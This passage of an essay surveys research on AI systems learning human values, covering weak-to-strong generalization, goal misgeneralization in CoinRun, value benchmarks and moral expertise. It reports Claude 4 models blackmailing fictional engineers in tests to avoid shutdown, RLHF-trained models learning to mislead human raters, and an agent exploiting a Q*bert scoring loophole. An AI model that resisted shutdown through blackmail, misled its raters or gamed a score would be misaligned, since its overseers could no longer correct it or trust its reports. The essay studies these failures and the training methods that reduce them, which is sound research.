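| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 188 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 |

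In Pong, D-REX scored −9.5, while the best demonstration scored 14. The reported figures also somewhat overstate D-REX's performance, because they come from the best of three training runs, chosen by the true score, which a designer who needed D-REX wouldn't have.

The Q*bert score came from a known loophole that gives a player almost unlimited points. The agent's score was about 26 times better than its teacher's, but someone who wanted to see the game played well might not think the agent played better. Without Q*bert, the average improvement over the best demonstration in the Atari games was 39%.

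D-REX assumes that the teacher does better than random behaviour and that adding noise makes the teacher's behaviour worse. Both assumptions are reasonable for a half-trained game player, whose skill shows in the bad moves it avoids. They fail for the procrastinator who relaxes for eight days and writes her paper on the ninth. If she tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to write it, she would finish on the second day on average and would nearly always be slightly better off. D-REX would rank the coin-tossing version below her usual behaviour, so it would tend to infer that she dislikes finishing early. Noise makes a habitual mistake less common, so D-REX treats the habit as something the teacher values.

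### How imitators can beat the people they imitate

Christiano argued that a perfect model of an expert only lets us mimic the expert. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved something similar for groups. If each member of a group is equally likely to answer any question, a perfect imitator of the group gets the group's average score, so at least one member does as well or better. But the user can change how the imitator picks its answers.

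Language models have a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, an imitator picks each option about as often as people did. Near 0, it almost always picks the most common one. Suppose that 40% of players find the winning move in a chess position, while the other 60% split evenly between six blunders. A perfect imitator plays the winning move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost every time near 0, because only 10% of players chose each blunder.

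Zhang and colleagues tested this with models that learned chess from records of games on the website Lichess. The models saw only the text of the moves and the results, and nobody gave them the rules. Each model learned from players below a certain rating:

| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating near temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 (about 1450 in another passage of the paper) |
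| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No better than its sources |

Lowering the temperature for the model trained on the weakest players raised its estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average. But the gain was much larger in a few positions, where an ordinary player might make a mistake that loses the game.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its sources were too alike. They found less variety in the moves of the group that included stronger players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. As in the theorem about learned rewards, a learner has less room to improve on better teachers. The researchers also say that their results aren't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts, because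 the model only removes errors.

A model can also surpass its sources in other ways. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained language models on texts by simulated experts about invented people and places, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. They describe three routes, each with its own condition:

| Route | What the texts must be like | Result |
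|---|---|---|
| Averaging out errors | Experts make different mistakes | With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right |
| Selecting specialists | Experts write more about what they know than about what they don't | With enough experts, the model got nearly everything right, even when each knew 1% |
| Combining knowledge | Facts have a common structure, and the texts include many examples of combining them | The model got 34% right on questions that no expert could answer, against 20% for a simple statistical shortcut |

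An expert who knows only 20% of the facts is wrong most of the time. Averaging the answers of 100 such experts still works because about 20 of them give the same right answer, while the other 80 or so give scattered wrong ones.

Combining facts from different experts was the hardest. If one expert knows where a woman works and another knows which country her employer is based in, the model has to put the two together. Rewording the facts in several ways raised the score to 37%, and having the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem into an easier one, because some expert knows the answer to each half.

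#### Mistakes that people share

Averaging people's judgements about values corrects their mistakes only to the extent that they make different ones. Some moral mistakes do vary in this way, as when one member of the hospital committee overlooks a test result in one patient's file and another overlooks a different result in someone else's. A system that learned from a hundred such committees and always gave the most common ranking would probably avoid most of these slips, even without a theory of fairness.

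But Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent. Suppose that 70% of people choose £50 today over £60 tomorrow, and that this is a mistake. An imitator at a temperature of 1 makes the mistake 70% of the time. Near 0, it makes the mistake almost every time, which is worse than the average person. Using a low temperature assumes that common choices are right and rare ones are wrong. This is an implicit error model, and it fails when most people are wrong, as they were about women's rights in 1776.

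Selecting specialists doesn't require independent errors, so it may work better. A patient who has spent four years on dialysis knows more than a surgeon about what waiting is like, and probably writes more about it. But people also write a lot about moral questions that make them angry, whether or not they understand the questions. Selection works only if the people who write most about a question are right about it more often than those who write less, and checking that would require knowing which answers are right.

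Combining knowledge could also improve moral judgements. One author may have shown that an animal feels pain, while another argues that we shouldn't farm animals that feel pain unless we have to. A model that knows both texts can conclude that we shouldn't farm that animal unless we have to, even if neither author has said so. If both premises are correct, the model has gone beyond both authors. A lot of moral argument works this way, and a system that has read much more than any person should be able to do more of it. But someone still has to supply the right moral premise. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills, which would be the closest equivalent to finding a moral premise that nobody has thought of.

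### Judging instead of doing

The proposal by Leike and colleagues depends on judging being easier than doing. Christiano and colleagues had already used preference learning in this way on Atari games in 2017. People compared pairs of recordings of an agent playing. The method required constant supervision. Brown and colleagues note that it needed thousands of comparisons while the agent was still learning.

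In the theorem's terms, the ideal teacher judges well but performs badly. Bad performance means a large gap between the teacher's score and the best possible score, and good judgement means a small error in the learned reward. For example, someone who crashes every spacecraft in a landing game can still see which of two landings was gentler. Asking for comparisons during training also helps, because the agent reaches situations that weren't in the earlier recordings as it improves.

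In questions of value, judging an answer is often as hard as producing one. A committee that ranks patients for kidney transplants is making a judgement, so checking its ranking means weighing the same considerations again. A city's design is easier to judge than to produce, because a resident can recognise a pleasant street without knowing how to plan one. But the resident may have to live there for years before noticing what is wrong with it.

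Even in pure moral argument, a person may recognise a good objection that they would never have thought of, much as a mathematician can check a proof without being able to find it. If the hospital committee had always counted waiting time from the date of referral, a system might point out that this penalises people who live far from a specialist, and the committee could recognise the problem at once. People judge much less reliably when an argument feels convincing for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

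Training a system on approval rewards it for finding such arguments. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. They approve 66% of its answers overall. If the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of those, overall approval rises to 78% even though the model is still right only 60% of the time.

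Jiaxin Wen and others reported this kind of change in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After training on human feedback, their models became better at convincing people that answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. Those tasks had right answers, so the researchers could tell that people had been fooled. When a moral argument changes a rater's mind, the rater may have learned something or been misled, and the training data looks the same in both cases.

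### Strong models with weak teachers

Eventually a system may produce work that people can't judge at all. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI looked for a way to study this before it happens. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human teacher:

1. Train the small model on a task with correct answers, then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
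2. Train a much larger model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

They measured success by the share of the gap that the larger model recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

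Burns and colleagues had reason to expect success because the larger model has already learned a lot from text. The teacher only has to indicate which skill to use, without conveying the skill itself. Similarly, if a child with a poor ear points out which notes of a tune sound wrong, a trained musician will soon understand the request and find wrong notes that the child missed.

The students nearly always did better than their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover over 40% when the teacher was closer to them in size. Predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer is the closest of the three tasks to learning values, and there students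 usually recovered only about 10%.

The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained only to match the labels should imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's, raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks to nearly 80%. Training a series of models, each somewhat larger than the last, helped with chess but not with predicting preferences.

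They list two ways their experiment may be too easy. Future systems will probably model human behaviour very well, which would make it easier for them to copy human mistakes than it was for the larger models to copy a small model's mistakes. The larger models had also read text by people who could do the tasks well, so they already had the skill that training needed to bring out. A model may not already have better-than-human moral judgement.

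#### What later work changed

Theoretical work has since identified some of the conditions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the student is limited mainly by the quality of the weak teacher and by the training objective. The teacher has to handle new cases fairly well and be about as confident as its accuracy justifies, and the student should stop training before it learns the teacher's errors. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as they disagree. Without those assumptions, disagreement could instead mean that the student is wrong.

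New training methods are designed to use weak labels more carefully. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) leaves out labels that are likely to do harm. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak teachers and adjusts each teacher's weight as the student learns.

The largest reported gain on preferences came in 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The nine copies recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The newsletter Import AI (2026) described this as automated research beating humans.

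One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, models the weak teacher's errors. It starts with the strong model's own probabilities for the answers to each example, estimates how reliable the teacher is on examples of that kind, and combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a probability of 70%, and the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the probability of A falls only to 61%, so A is still the more likely answer. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, it falls to 21% and the method switches to B.

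The method is consistent with the theorem that behaviour alone can't separate mistakes from values, because the method also assumes that the strong model's predictions are informative. That is reasonable if the model was trained on many good answers to similar questions. If it also learned a mistake that most people make, its predictions will match the teacher's error and the method won't correct the label.

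The 97% result was also limited in scope. The strong model had about four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics and coding, but another method worked in mathematics and failed in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried the method with the explicit error model on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's opinions properly. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says in its headline that the results "vanished in production", which is fair for that trial, but the trial covered only one method.

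Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* that success on one set of preferences may not carry over to another. They trained eight-billion-parameter student models on labels from much smaller teachers, using three collections of preference judgements about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They then tested each student on collections it hadn't seen. One student recovered more than 1,500% of the gap on its own collection but did slightly worse than its weak teacher on another.

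A figure like 1,500% is possible when the gap is tiny. If the teacher scores 80.0%, the ceiling is 80.1% and the student gets 81.5%, the student has "recovered" 1,500% of the gap by improving 1.5 points. Le and colleagues therefore also report plain differences in accuracy. Their own method is designed to keep the student's internal representations close to what they were before training. It came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one of its students still scored 2.6 points below the weak teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

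In these experiments on preferences, the "correct" answers are mostly judgements that people or other AI models had already made. A student that recovers the whole gap has learned to predict those judgements as well as a model trained on them directly. It has outdone a small model standing in for people, but it hasn't shown better judgement than whoever supplied the answers. The nine Claude agents also depended on a scoring service that held the correct labels and returned their scores as often as they asked. A team running the same search on whether the creatures in Dai's computer game matter would have no labels to give the scoring service.

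## Whether learned values hold up in unfamiliar situations

A system can agree with people on every training case and still have learned to follow some other feature that always accompanied what people valued. Researchers test for this after training by giving the system cases where the two no longer occur together and observing which one it follows.

### Values and the features that come with them

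*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical healthcare assistant that watches a patient choose doctors who take time to explain treatments. By coincidence, all these doctors work in family medicine. If the assistant has learned why the patient chose them, it will recommend any doctor who explains things well. If it has learned only that the patient chooses family doctors, it may steer the patient away from specialists who would have suited them better.

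Their test turns this into a measurement. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples of an imaginary user choosing between two AI tools. In every example, a moral value and a superficial feature go together. The model then has to predict the user's choice between two new tools, in which the researchers have swapped the superficial features:

| | Value | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Tool the user always chose | Avoids harm | Formal |
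| Tool the user always rejected | Fairness | Informal |
| New tool that keeps the value | Avoids harm | Informal |
| New tool that keeps the style | Fairness | Formal |

The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the tool that keeps the value. Random guessing between the two options would score 0.5. Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 0.30 over about 105,000 answers. All nine scored below chance, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

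Forty examples helped no more than five, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to go by the underlying value, the average score rose only to 0.33. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the superficial features. Scores also varied by value, with models following tradition 51% of the time but doing much worse with values such as keeping promises and self-improvement.

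The value and the style always went together in the examples, so the user's choices fit either explanation, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that keeps the value isn't always reasonable. The score measures which explanation a model assumes when the evidence fits both, so a low score doesn't mean that the model misread the evidence. Assuming that style matters more is still a bad default for an assistant that books medical appointments, since most patients care more about how good a doctor is than how formal.

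The researchers also tested people, but on an easier task. When told which value the user held, participants predicted the user's choice 91% of the time. The models also did well when told which values the options stood for, so their difficulty was in working out the value from the choices. The participants didn't have to do that, and might also have struggled.

All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier. They learned about the user only from examples in the prompt, so the result is better evidence about how a model learns about a new user than about how firmly it holds the values its developers trained into it.

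### What training on one value does to the others

When developers train a model to be more honest or more caring, they also change how it behaves in other respects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite work in which training models to be more empathetic made them likelier to promote conspiracy theories. They wanted to predict such side effects before anyone trains the model:

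1. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its model Claude should behave.
2. They trained copies of four openly available models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each on a single value. They covered 49 of the values this way, using two training methods.
3. They put each copy in invented situations where two values conflict, and had another language model score how well its actions served each value.
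4. They recorded how much training on each of the 49 values had changed the model's behaviour on each of the 66.

That makes 3,234 effects for each model and training method. Suppose a model acts honestly in 60% of the conflicts that involve honesty, and a copy trained on kindness does so in 70%. The training has closed a quarter of the gap between 60% and 100%, so the effect is 0.25. If the copy had acted honestly in 45%, it would have lost a quarter of the original 60%, so the effect would be −0.25.

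Similarity between the written descriptions of the values hardly predicted these effects. A ranking based on the assumption that values with similar descriptions rise and fall together had a correlation of 0.05 with the actual ranking, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

Comparing the model's internal activity worked better. For each value, Liu and colleagues gave the original model responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it, and measured how its activity differed between the two. Values with similar differences tended to change together, and the best method of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45. No such method could have exceeded about 0.89, because a similarity score is the same in both directions, while training on kindness may affect honesty more than the reverse.

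A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. A developer could use it to decide which side effects to check first, but would still have to check them. The failure of the written descriptions may matter more in practice, because it means a committee can't tell which values will support each other in training just by reading the document that lists them.

Liu and colleagues also trained copies of one model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted text into the conversation that made it look as if the model had already started to act against its values. Models were more likely to return to their values when the values in their set had similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43. If this holds for larger models, values that conflict internally could weaken a model in situations its developers didn't foresee.

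### Teaching examples and teaching reasons

Anthropic studied how training carries over to unfamiliar situations because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests they acted on their own, reading emails and using software.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it took the harmful option in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads.

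| Extra training | Size | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI turning down the harmful option in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples with reasons | about 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which an AI gives thoughtful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

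To produce the examples with reasons, the researchers told a model to think carefully about its ethical position, then deleted that instruction before training on the answers. The AI made the right choice in both sets of examples, so the drop from 15% to 3% came from how it discussed the choice. The explanations were in the text a user would see, not in the model's private reasoning.

The advice conversations are the better test of whether learning carries over, because they differ more from the scenarios. A person faces the dilemma in these conversations and the AI only talks about it, yet training on them changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. But the advice had to be good. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the trained model made harmful choices 19% of the time, hardly better than with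 no extra training.

Training on scenarios like those in the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but did not improve behaviour in a wider automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed this remaining misbehaviour.

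These results favour teaching reasons, but they don't separate the effect of the reasons from that of other improvements in the answers, because the rewriting step changed the AI's advice as well as its explanations. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work and that their tests cover a limited set of failures.

#### When reading about good behaviour was not enough

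In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging result from a related method, tested on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. After the model's general training on text, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

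On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy that had read about good behaviour did best and the one that had read about bad behaviour did worst, as expected. In more realistic conversations, the two copies that had read documents behaved about equally well, and both did as well as or better than the third. When the copies acted as agents, no two differed significantly on average.

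On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour even did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. OpenAI had no good explanation, but suggested that either set of documents might help the model recognise ethical failures and so learn from later training.

The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so a model can read many reasons for behaving well and still act no better in a realistic setting. Yet Anthropic found that training on documents about its constitution, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the improvement from such documents lasted through further reinforcement learning.

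Differences in the later training might explain the conflict. Anthropic's training rewarded harmless behaviour, which could have strengthened what the model had learned from the documents. OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers to problems mostly unrelated to ethics. The documents differed too, so the experiments don't show which difference mattered.

Three months later, another OpenAI team reported that rewarding good behaviour directly had wide effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model given the same amount of training without those conversations.

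They then restricted the conversations to health, and the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health. When they instead left out health and science, it still improved on health questions scored against standards written by doctors. The trained model was also harder to push into giving harmful advice, though it still followed helpful instructions.

On present evidence, models generalise better from examples that come with good reasons than from examples alone. Anthropic made the most direct comparison and found a large difference. But Jagadeesh and colleagues got broad improvements by rewarding good conduct in varied situations, and Anthropic also found that variety helped. Its model improved faster on the blackmail tests when the training conversations included software tools, even though the model never needed them. These results are encouraging for the view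 that generalising about values is an ordinary learning problem, since better training data did make values carry over better.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers saw learned goals fail in new settings before they tested language models for this problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. The agents learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but ran past the coin.

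The researchers called this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. They thought it might be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do much more harm than the accidents a clumsy agent causes.

The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and gave it points only for that. But going right earned just as many points in training and seems to have been easier to learn. Specifying the right goal therefore doesn't ensure that a system will learn it.

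Another of their experiments resembles the Deep Value Benchmark. An agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice came from the agent's own tendencies.

In a third game, the agent collected keys and earned points for opening chests with them. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers changed the game to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. It treated the keys as an end rather than a means, as a system might if it learned from the hospital committee to favour long waits for their own sake.

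#### What later work found

In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels. A program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%, which suggests that the agent mostly got coins by accident on its way to the wall.

More varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere.

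But 2% isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games. In two of them, ordinary training kept failing until about 10% of the levels could reveal the mistake. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels, an agent that always runs to the corner already gets about 99% of the possible reward, so training does little to change its behavior.

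Their remedy uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

The corner-running agent's regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner but high when it's somewhere else. A second program therefore looks for the levels with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is almost as low as possible will also do almost as well as possible on any mix of the levels considered. In the cheese game, all their regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels could reveal the mistake. In the keys-and-chests game, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly.

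An agent could also ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explored this approach in CoinRun and found signs that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. This is a problem for Armstrong's proposal, in which a system first detects that familiar features no longer occur together, because an agent that has never represented the coin can't detect that the coin has moved.

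Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable on the levels that reveal a mistake. A programmer who moves the cheese in a maze still knows where it is, but the hospital doesn't already know the right decision for a patient who would gain 200 years from the new organ.

### How steady people's own answers are

If people's answers to strange moral questions changed from week to week but their answers to ordinary ones did not, people would be poor guides in the cases where a system most needs guidance. Alexander's argument that familiar concepts diverge in extreme cases might lead us to expect this, since a person drawn to several moral theories would more often waver between conflicting answers.

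The evidence doesn't clearly show that people's moral judgements are less stable in unfamiliar situations. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compares judgements about *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which harming one person would save others, with answers to two questionnaires about morality in general. Few people ever face such a dilemma, but on three measures people's judgements about the dilemmas were about as stable as their answers to the questionnaires.

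Moral judgments were not very stable in a study that asked people about the same dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. The correlation between ratings from different sessions was 0.66. The researchers' summary, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), reports that people who changed their rating the second time often didn't keep the change the third time. Tests of how reflectively someone thinks didn't predict who would change. Much of the change looks like random variation rather than people reconsidering their views.

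A third study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, resembles the hospital example. It surveyed people on which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated the same questions ten times over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10–18% of the time.

Inconsistency in people's answers limits how well any system can appear to do. If someone gives their usual answer 85% of the time, a system that always predicts that answer will look wrong the other 15% of the time. When the changes are random, designers can ask several times, and the majority of three answers would match the person's usual one about 94% of the time. But repeating the question can't correct the error when the person usually misjudges a case.

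People can also give steady ratings without agreeing with each other. Ann and Ben could each give the same answer every week for a year and still disagree about whether the Finn or the Costa Rican is happier. Sacrificial dilemmas are unusual mainly in how they combine familiar things. People know what death is and what it is to hurt someone, but they have much less to go on when they consider a patient who might live 250 years, or creatures that live in a computer game.

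### New to the model, but not to humanity

In each experiment on AI systems, people could say what counted as a good answer before the test began. The designers of CoinRun wanted the agent to reach the coin, and Kutasov and colleagues counted blackmail as wrong. Liu and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which could recognise honesty only because people had written so much about it. "Unfamiliar" in these tests therefore means new to the model but not to people, as children are new to a system trained only on adult patients.

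A subject left out of a model's special training may still be familiar to it. Jagadeesh and colleagues left out health and science, but the model's earlier training data covered both. The model had already learned what doctors consider good advice, so the experiment tested whether its new habits would carry over to a familiar subject.

One way to get closer to a situation that no human has faced is to go back to a time when nobody had faced it:

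1. Train a model only on writing from before a certain date.
2. Ask it moral questions that arose after that date.
3. Compare its answers with what people concluded once they had lived with the question.

For example, researchers could ask a model with a cut-off of 1900 who should control the air above a farm once machines can fly across it, and see whether its answer matches the one American law eventually gave. To show that the model had done better than the people it learned from, the researchers would also need to know how people in 1900 answered similar questions. They would need many such questions, since a model could get one right by luck.

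Keeping later ideas out of the training data would be difficult. A scanned book may have a modern introduction, and one page of it could reveal the answer. There is also much less writing from before 1900 than a modern model normally learns from, so a failure might show only that the model was weak.

Tianyi Qiu and colleagues came close to this test in 2024 with *ProgressGym*, a set of language models adapted to writing from nine centuries. One of its tasks is to predict how values will change. But the models were adapted from modern ones already trained on text about later events, so they can't show what a learner would conclude without that knowledge.

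Even a perfectly clean version would judge the model against later human answers, and the result could depend on which later date the researchers picked. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed forced sterilisation. Suppose a model trained on writing from before 1880 condemned such laws. Researchers would mark it wrong if they scored it against the court's view in 1927, but right if they used today's view. If the model also gave an answer that people won't accept until 2100, today's researchers would mark that answer wrong.

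## Who counts as an expert on values, and how a better judge could be recognised

To recognise a system as a better judge of values than they are, today's experts would need some standard other than their present opinions.

*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) explains why such a standard is hard to find. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen because keeping the queen usually helps it win, and it could correct that estimate from the results of its games. But to correct a value that isn't a means to anything else, a system seems to need a further standard, and that standard would then be its real goal.

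Petersen discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values Bostrom has described in an envelope. The machine can improve its guesses by learning about Bostrom, because the contents of the envelope determine what counts as an improvement. If two such machines disagreed, anyone could open the envelope and see which was closer, but there is no comparable record of human values in general to check guesses against.

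### Whether anyone is an expert on right and wrong

*Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible and that designers can build it into a machine. Philosophers dispute whether even people can have moral expertise.

Peter Singer defended the idea of moral expertise in a short 1972 article, *Moral Experts*. He was answering philosophers who thought that their profession had no special claim to say what is right. Singer pointed out that to reach a sound moral view, a person has to gather the facts, decide which of them matter, apply moral principles to them and guard against bias. He argued that someone trained to spot bad arguments, who understands moral concepts well and can think about such questions full time, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone with none of these advantages.

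Singer's argument gives a reason to expect better answers on average, but not a way to check any particular answer. Michael Cholbi made this difficulty central in 2007 and called it the *credentials problem*. People who need advice on hard moral questions can't tell an expert from a confident fraud, because anyone who could check the adviser's answers would have little need of the adviser. Patients who know no medicine can still judge a doctor by whether the fever went down, but moral advice has no obvious equivalent.

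Cholbi later argued in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) that part of being a moral expert is knowing the correct or best moral theory. If he is right, the credentials problem gets worse, because anyone checking an expert's credentials must first know which theory is best.

Experts also disagree with one another. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* suggests that people who study moral reasoning may well become better at it. But it also reports Autumn Fiester's objection that hospital ethicists disagree extensively about what is permissible and what is obligatory.

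A designer can avoid the disagreement by choosing one expert, as the makers of an early program called MedEthEx did. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how a medical ethicist rated possible responses to each case on four duties, such as respect for the patient's autonomy, and marked the response she thought right. The program then found a rule that fitted all her judgements. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it approximated what its trainer would have advised.

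Most philosophers side with Singer. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it. They disagree about what it consists of, and they have an obvious interest in believing that their own training helps.

Part of the dispute may come from expecting too much of an expert. Jones and Schroeter (2016), in *Moral Expertise*, argue that the case against moral experts looks stronger than it is because it concentrates on verdicts about what is right, all things considered. A nurse on a dialysis ward may be no better than anyone else at ranking patients for kidneys, yet she may notice that one of the committee's rules humiliates people. A system could also be an expert in this limited way, and the committee could confirm what the system had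 noticed.

Some philosophers object to taking moral judgements on trust, even if experts exist. *A plea for moral deference*, which defends the practice, lists their descriptions of it, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". A common explanation is that people who defer may do the right thing without understanding why it is right. If the hospital committee adopts a system's ranking of patients for its new organ without understanding the reasons, it won't know what to do when the next case is slightly different. But deferring can be the responsible choice. For example, a committee member whose friend is on the waiting list should probably let someone else decide.

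### What a person wants and what is right

"Better than expert" is easier to define when the question is what somebody wants. The woman choosing between £50 today and £60 tomorrow has some authority about what she wants that no outsider has. If a system tells her that she really wants to join the navy, and she tries it, thinks it over and still disagrees, that is strong evidence against the system. But she can be wrong. She may misremember how much she enjoyed spending money in the past, and a friend may realise before she does that she hates her job.

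Her authority provides a partial check, because a system can predict how she will feel about a decision in a year, and someone can ask her then. The check fails if the system has changed what she wants in the meantime, or if she has been deceiving herself all year.

Nobody has the same authority over which patient should get a kidney. Each patient knows best what dialysis is like for them, but each also wants the kidney. Even if the committee knew exactly what every patient, doctor and taxpayer wanted, it would still have to decide how to weigh those wants against each other, and whether some should count at all, such as a donor's wish to help only people of their own race. A system could therefore know better than anyone what people want without being especially good at judging what is right.

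People who define what is right as what humanity would want after reflection, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, may see the second question as a harder version of the first. They still have to decide whose reflection counts and what to do when people reach different conclusions.

### When there may be nothing further to find

Ann and Ben give different weights to satisfaction and positive emotion when they judge how happy someone is. Suppose that neither of them is mistaken, because nothing about the meaning of "happy" or about what people care about settles the weight on satisfaction more precisely than somewhere from 0.3 to 0.7. If that weight is w, the two lives they disagreed about score as follows:

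Finn: 9w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 3w

Costa Rican: 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w

The Finn scores higher only if w is above 0.5. Some acceptable weights are above 0.5 and others are below it, so there is no fact about which of the two is happier. Other comparisons have a definite answer. A Dane who scores 8 for satisfaction and 5 for positive emotion gets 5 + 3w, one point below the Finn whatever the weight.

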